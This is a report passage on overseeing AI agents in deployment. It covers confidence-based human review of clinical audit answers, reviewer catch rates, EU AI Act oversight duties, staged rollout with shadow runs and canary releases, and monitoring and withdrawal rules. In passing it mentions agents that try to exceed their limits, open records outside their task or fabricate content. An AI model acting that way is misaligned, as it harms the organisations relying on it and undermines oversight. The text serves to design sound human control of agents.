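Chatrath and colleagues tested the procedure on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question about past care. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan, compare blood tests from before and after, and apply a medical standard. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. Each of the 16 systems answered 750 cases, 375 in each half.

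The table shows results for six of them at the 76 percent target. The ranking score is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| System | Correct without review (first half) | Ranking score | Cases sent to review | Estimated correct after review | Lower bound |
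|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% (failed) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On the unseen cases, the published figures imply that 45 percent of the Sonnet answers sent to review were wrong, compared with 16 percent of those accepted without review. The implied figures for GPT-5.4, which had more cases sent to review, were 44 and 22 percent.

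A confidence threshold can work even if the stated percentages are inaccurate. An agent that reports 95 percent confidence when it is right and 90 percent when it is wrong is overconfident, but a threshold between the two would separate all its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy and the ranking score were almost unrelated across the 16 systems, so an organisation can't infer one from the other.

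The two systems differed more on the second half. The study's breakdown by type of answer implies that Sonnet 5 got 75.2 percent of those cases right without review and GPT-5.4 got 69.3 percent. This gap contributes to Sonnet's higher final score but doesn't explain the different amounts of review, since the researchers had already fixed the thresholds.

A system with a good ranking score can still send too many cases to review if it uses few confidence values. Qwen had the best score but used a limited set of values, so moving the threshold by one value sent a large batch of cases to review. Its policy exceeded the target by 11 points but sent 62 percent of cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could meet the requirement only by sending every case to review. Such jumps may also explain part of the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, which is a reason to compare systems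 at several targets.

The study also tested a rule that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a person and used confidence only for the yes and no answers. On average, this rule needed slightly less review than confidence alone (48.9 versus 53.0 percent of cases), although the researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate answers were right only about half the time, so the type of answer was itself a useful warning. Confidence still helped to separate right from wrong answers within each type, which supports using both answer type and confidence.

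### What the study assumes about reviewers

No one reviewed any cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 percent of the cases sent to a person would end up correct, and calculated the results from that assumption. They describe every pass as conditional on it.

The 90 percent is the share of reviewed cases that are correct after review, including those that were already right when they reached the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers correct. In the example of 1,000 runs, a 90 percent catch rate makes 95 percent of the reviewed cases correct, and a 13.6 percent catch rate makes 60 percent correct. For Sonnet 5, 61 of the 111 unseen cases sent to review were already right. To bring the total to 90 percent, reviewers would have to correct about 39 of the 50 errors, a catch rate of 78 percent, without making any correct case wrong.

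The policies would still have passed with somewhat worse reviewers. Sonnet's policy needed 67.7 percent of reviewed cases to end up correct, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 28 percent. GPT-5.4's needed 80.5 percent, or a catch rate of about 56 percent. Both would have failed at the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment. Clinicians checking a medical record may do far better than testers approving commands, but the study gives no evidence either way.

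Assuming a lower value also increases the amount of review needed. The table shows how much review the two systems needed at the 76 percent target when the researchers chose new policies under different assumptions.

| Reviewed cases assumed to end up correct | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% reviewed | 68.8% reviewed |
| 90% | 29.6% reviewed | 39.2% reviewed |
| 100% | 25.6% reviewed | 27.2% reviewed |

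With perfect reviewers, the two systems need almost the same amount of review, so most of GPT-5.4's disadvantage depends on how good the reviewers are as well as on the model's confidence.

The 76 percent target is modest. It allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, and it is less than four points above what either system achieved alone on the first half. The estimated results for these two systems were higher, at 83 to 86 percent, but those estimates rely on the assumed reviewers. At a target of 85 percent, every system had to send more than 90 percent of its cases to a person. This is partly because the method's extra five points required a policy to reach 90 percent on the first half, which was the most the assumed reviewers could deliver. A company that needs 99 percent of its payments to be right would have to find or train much better reviewers, or choose an easier task.

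The target also applies only to the final answer. About 22 percent of all runs contained a serious fault in how the agent reached its answer. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53 to 70 percent.

All of this applies to one kind of job, in which the agent searches records and then gives an answer. The researchers leave policies for interrupting an agent midway to future work. For a computer-use agent, a review based on final confidence works only if the agent stops at a draft. If it has already submitted the claim, a reviewer can only correct any errors afterward.

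### Where the law requires human oversight

An organisation can't always choose the cheapest policy, because some laws require a person to oversee the system. The European Union's AI Act does so for uses it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

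Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, which leaves room for a policy under which people review only some cases. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

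According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk with no power to reject the agent's work would not meet this standard. Under the same article, the organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks.

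As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that other EU laws already regulate. Systems introduced before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

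A computer-use agent's intended use determines whether it is high-risk. Archiving paid invoices is unlikely to qualify. According to the law firm William Fry, high-risk uses in finance include assessing a person's creditworthiness, setting credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The firm also notes that when a system has a broad intended purpose, one high-risk use within that purpose makes the whole system high-risk. This could matter for general-purpose agents, because the supplier's instructions and advertising help define the purpose. Financial institutions can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign suitable people to oversee the system.

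In health care, the European Commission treats an AI system as high-risk if it decides whether someone is eligible for preventive screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that category, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. A clinic that runs one agent of each kind on the same patient records could therefore have oversight duties under this rule for only the first.

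Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum catch rate and requires no test with planted errors, so the legal duty is not evidence that oversight catches errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of automation bias, the design of the system and the setting where people use it. For example, a provider can warn a bank's staff about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many cases each of them must check per hour.

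Chatrath and colleagues also point to earlier research on government algorithms, which found that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. But a policy that passes a READY test may still be unlawful if it leaves out a person the law requires, and the researchers say their procedure does not replace legal or regulatory checks. A bank using an agent for credit decisions would therefore have to meet the legal requirement first, then measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers stop.

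## Moving in stages from trial runs to wider use

An agent and its review policy can pass every test on past cases and still fail on new work. Organisations can limit the consequences by giving the agent more freedom in stages and requiring evidence before each stage.

Krentsel and colleagues propose four stages for software written by agents: replays of past conditions, shadow runs, release to a small group, and gradual release to everyone. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that help keep online services running, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) add a period of supervised actions before the release to a small group. The table adapts this sequence to an agent that enters supplier invoices.

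| Stage | What the agent may do | What to measure | What permits the next stage | What forces a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Work in a sandbox on copies of finished cases | Errors against known right answers | Error target met on cases the developers haven't used | A fault, which needs a repair and new test cases |
| Shadow runs | Process current cases, with its output only compared | Differences from staff results, and who was right | Target met again, with every difference explained | Unexplained errors or attempts to exceed its limits: back to past cases |
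| Every result approved | Prepare drafts that a person accepts or rejects | Errors in drafts, and the reviewers' catch rate | Both figures meet their targets, and staff can undo an entry | More errors than in the shadow runs: back to shadow runs |
| Small share, sampled review | Finish about 5 percent of cases alone | Errors in a random sample, complaints and reversals | Enough checked cases to support the target, and no severe error | A severe error or too many sampled errors: back to approving everything |
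| Wider use within fixed limits | Finish permitted kinds of case, up to a set value and volume | The same, plus changes in the model, software and cases | Each new kind of case starts again with past cases | The same triggers, or a change that makes the evidence stale |

### From past cases to approved drafts

Before the trial begins, the organisation should set its conditions for moving to the next stage, pausing and stopping. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of AI in medicine, recommends this, along with measuring how well the existing process works. An organisation that doesn't know how often its clerks enter invoices wrongly can't tell whether an agent's 3 percent error rate is an improvement.

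Past cases are safe to test on, but they can give misleading results. Zhao and colleagues point out that records over-represent problems that somebody detected and documented. The recorded answers may also be wrong. If a clerk entered an invoice incorrectly last year and nobody noticed, the test will count the agent's correct entry as an error.

Shadow runs avoid some of this by using current cases, but they require some setup for a computer-use agent. If the clerk enters an invoice first, the agent will find it already in the system, so the agent needs a copy of the records from before the clerk started. If the next page appears only after someone presses "Submit", the agent needs a copy of the software to continue.

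The clerk also shouldn't see the agent's answer before finishing, because it could influence the clerk's own. Great Ormond Street Hospital took this precaution with a model that predicts how long patients will stay. Over six months in 2024, the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions, and clinicians saw none of the predictions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

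A shadow run can expose faults quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that watches a live agent for fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the program wrongly flagged a star-rating field that was legitimately repeated across about ten sources. In live use, this false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the program raised no alarms during the 26-day trial that followed. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, adds that shadow runs can reveal missing data and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing.

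Once a person approves every draft, the organisation can plant errors in some drafts and measure how many the reviewers catch. The results are a better guide to when to move to the next stage than users' confidence in the agent. Developers at the software company Zup began by approving every action and switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew, according to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026).

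### Releasing a small share

Software engineers call a release to a small share of users or cases a canary release. It helps most when errors take time to discover. Suppose a company receives 200 invoices a week, the agent enters 8 percent of them wrongly, and suppliers start to complain after four weeks. By then, the agent will have made about 64 errors if it handles every invoice, but only about three if it handles 5 percent of them.

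A small release helps less if staff are equally likely to notice each error immediately. If they immediately notice one error in ten, the agent will make ten errors on average before anyone notices one, whatever share of the invoices it handles. A small release then mainly gives staff time to check a larger fraction of the agent's work. The company should choose the 5 percent at random from the permitted cases, because staff might otherwise give the agent the easy ones.

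*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting an explicit stop condition for a canary release and stating who has the authority to stop it. The agent must not change itself during the trial, or the organisation will be watching a different version from the one it tested. For agents that modify records, the paper suggests that shadow runs or approval may work better than a live canary release. An invoice agent whose entries are hard to correct should therefore spend longer writing drafts for approval.

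*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, advises full deployment only after testing the monitoring and the procedure for restoring the old system. Some tasks may always need human approval. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally leaves decisions to Claude Code's automatic action check, but verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

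### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean trial:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, an organisation can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Reaching that confidence takes 59 runs without a failure for a rate under 5 percent and 299 for a rate under 1 percent. If any runs fail, more runs are needed.

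| Failures in the trial | Runs needed to support a rate under 5% | Runs needed to support a rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

One failure in 59 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. The team can't simply extend the trial to 93 runs whenever this happens, because that gives a poor agent another chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 percent would pass a fixed 59-run trial about 5 percent of the time, but about 7.5 percent of the time with the extension.

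A team does better to choose the longer trial from the start. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, so the short trial rejects many good agents. The same agent has a 76 percent chance of passing the longer trial, which allows one failure in 93 runs. If the team repairs the agent after a failure, the count returns to zero because the earlier runs tested a different version.

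The calculation also requires independent, representative cases. Chatrath and colleagues don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases, and they group related cases, such as several from one customer. Fifty-nine invoices from three suppliers may be closer to three trials than to 59 if the supplier's invoice layout determines whether the agent succeeds.

A run should also count as clean only if someone would have noticed an error. Supporting a true error rate under 5 percent takes 59 runs without a detected error if reviewers catch every error, but 99 if they catch 60 percent. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, it would take about 440. Careful checks against known answers therefore provide evidence much faster than a long series of routine approvals.

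### Errors a short pilot can't rule out

If an agent sends a $40,000 payment to the wrong supplier once in every 1,000 runs, it has an 82 percent chance of completing a 200-run pilot without making this mistake. In wider use, at 200 runs a week, it would make the mistake about ten times a year.

The clean pilot would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent. At $40,000 per error, the expected loss could still be up to $600 a run. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean runs, and the expected loss could still be up to $40 a run.

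A pilot may contain no attacks or unusual events, so the organisation needs other ways to limit the losses they could cause, such as an account that can't send large payments without approval. It should keep those limits after a successful pilot, because the pilot provides almost no evidence that they are unnecessary.

### What makes earlier evidence stale

A new model version can behave differently even if it is better overall. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, saw this when it moved a customer-support agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had looked up the customer's details without explicit instructions, but GPT-5 sometimes replied without looking them up. One added instruction solved the problem, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026). The bank runs its full set of tests before changing models.

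The software the agent uses can change while the model stays the same. A supplier might move a button, add a warning or change what a field accepts. Krentsel and colleagues recommend recording the important assumptions about the surrounding system and monitoring whether they still hold. For the invoice agent, these assumptions might cover the software version, the screen resolution and the list of fields on the entry page.

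A change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate even if neither the agent nor the software changes. Suppose the agent makes errors on 2 percent of domestic invoices and 20 percent of foreign ones. If foreign invoices increase from 5 to 30 percent of the total, the overall error rate rises from 2.9 to 7.4 percent. Reporting errors separately for each kind of case would reveal the reason.

An agent can appear to improve when its reviewers have only become less careful. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of these report eight faulty drafts per 100 and miss two. If they grow used to approving drafts and catch only half, they report five and miss five, though the agent is no better. Regularly planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch can show whether a drop in reported errors comes from a better agent or less careful review.

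Some changes can be tested without months of new trials. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes running a new version in shadow mode beside the active one, on the same live inputs, and comparing their outputs. The invoice team could repeat its past cases, run this comparison and examine every invoice where the two versions differ. If the change affects what the agent may do, the team should also resume approving every draft.

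### Monitoring and withdrawal

Zhao and colleagues recommend monitoring how often the agent declines to act, how often people overrule it, how often they reverse its actions, and which kinds of problem fall outside its permitted work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds data-leak alerts and unusual patterns of tool use to the list. For example, an invoice agent that suddenly opens employee records deserves attention even if its invoices are still correct.

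Staff still need to check finished work at random because these signs can miss silent failures. Suppose the invoice agent normally makes errors in 2 percent of cases, and staff thoroughly check 50 random results each week. They agree in advance to withdraw its permission to work alone if they find four or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance that a week's sample triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|
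| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 75% |

This trigger would cause about one false alarm a year. It would usually detect a rise to 10 percent within two weeks, but detecting a rise to 5 percent would take about four weeks on average. A larger sample would detect smaller changes sooner but would require more checking.

A single severe event, such as a leaked record or an unauthorised payment, should stop the agent at once, whatever the average error rate. Krentsel and colleagues argue that monitoring limits damage only if each alert triggers a response chosen beforehand, such as halting the release, sending fewer cases to the agent or restoring the previous system.

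The response to a problem can depend on what went wrong. *Governed Capability Evolution* distinguishes between immediate removal, a return to sandbox or shadow runs, and restriction to lower-risk settings. If errors appear only on foreign invoices, staff could process those themselves and leave domestic ones to the agent. If nobody knows what is causing the errors, the agent should stop making live changes until someone finds out.

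### Reported deployments

Gupta and colleagues describe in detail how Nubank gradually rolls out new versions of its customer-support agents, starting them on 1 to 5 percent of traffic. For its card-delivery agent, the bank tried ten versions, starting each at 1 percent and then increasing the share. It used earlier tests to rule out unpromising versions.

The table shows results for five agents, in percentage points. Satisfaction is a score based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service after a support conversation.

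| Agent's subject | Change in satisfaction | Change in cases resolved without staff | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Versions of the card-delivery agent that did better in the earlier tests also tended to do better with customers, which supports testing on past cases before release. But the gains don't measure the effect of the gradual rollout, because later versions could look up deliveries and order replacement cards, while the original could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. The results also come from the bank's own staff, measure satisfaction rather than harm, and concern agents that call software tools directly instead of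 operating a screen.

*DragonCrawl* (2026) describes a system closer to a computer-use agent, in which a language model operates mobile apps to test them. Its developers began with well-understood tasks and continued to check a sample of runs by hand. They believe that attempting everything at once would have failed, but they did not try it.

### What surveys say about human approval

In 2026, VentureBeat, a technology publication, asked organisations whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Among those using autonomous agents, the share that allowed some such changes or planned to within a year fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 percent (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

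The 56 percent figure is based on about 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents, because it excludes the 16 percent whose organisations use no autonomous agents. Renascence, a site that summarises business news, gives the July sample as 108 enterprises. The drop is larger than chance would normally produce in random samples of this size, but the respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 53 percent of the August sample and 44 percent of July's. The figure among these decision-makers also fell, from 88 to 61 percent, so the change in the sample's makeup doesn't explain the whole drop.

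The cause is unknown, and July may have been unusually high. In an earlier VentureBeat survey, which Machine Learning Times republished, the share was two-thirds, though that survey may have covered a different group.

In an August survey, 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that in the previous year at least one AI agent or feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that affected customers. Passing internal tests is therefore a weak reason to skip supervised live work. The survey doesn't measure how often agents fail, since one organisation may have released dozens.

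Other surveys give very different figures because their questions differ. The consultancy Caylent found that 98 percent of enterprise leaders would let agents make live changes autonomously under specific conditions (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). In a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). Leaders can be willing to allow autonomy with safeguards and still keep it narrow today. None of these surveys measures whether the cautious organisations had fewer losses.

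### Whether staging reduces harm

No published study appears to compare staged with immediate deployment of agents. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 language-model systems for running online services and found only two that could make changes. Neither had a controlled comparison of its results in live operation. Such comparisons are possible, since Narya, an earlier automated system with a limited set of repairs, went through nine experiments in live use.

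Gradual release is established practice in ordinary software, and Krentsel and colleagues draw on that experience. But its wide use doesn't show how much harm it prevents, and there seems to be no sound estimate that would apply to computer-use agents. The main reason to release an agent in stages is that a fault found after four weeks does less damage if the agent has handled only a few cases, provided that staff act on it.

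### The cost of waiting

Models improve so quickly that a better one might arrive before a staged trial ends, and the count of cases would then have to start again. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the best reported binary completion rate rose from 20.6 percent in June to 44.33 percent in December. A company that processes 200 invoices a week and gives the agent 5 percent of them would need about six weeks to collect 59 cases and about 30 weeks to collect 299.

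Much of the preparation carries over to each new model. The company can reuse its sandbox, past cases and comparison program, as long as it keeps some cases that nobody has used to tune the agent. It can also finish the trial with the current model and test the next one in shadow mode. A higher benchmark score is no reason to skip these tests, because a model that is better on average can be worse at entering the company's invoices.

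The objection is stronger for cheap, reversible work. Suppose the agent saves $2 on each of 200 invoices a week, so a ten-week delay costs $4,000. If immediate release has a one-in-four chance of the fault that produced 64 errors, and each error costs $60, the expected loss is $960. A ten-week trial would cost more than it could save, though a two-week trial might be worthwhile. If each error cost $2,000, the expected loss would be $32,000, which would easily justify the longer trial.

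Krentsel and colleagues likewise argue that the effort put into gathering evidence should increase with risk. Routine changes can rely on automated tests that take little effort, while changes that are hard to reverse need more realistic trials and more human attention. A company in a hurry can therefore shorten the stages for draft invoices without shortening them for payments.
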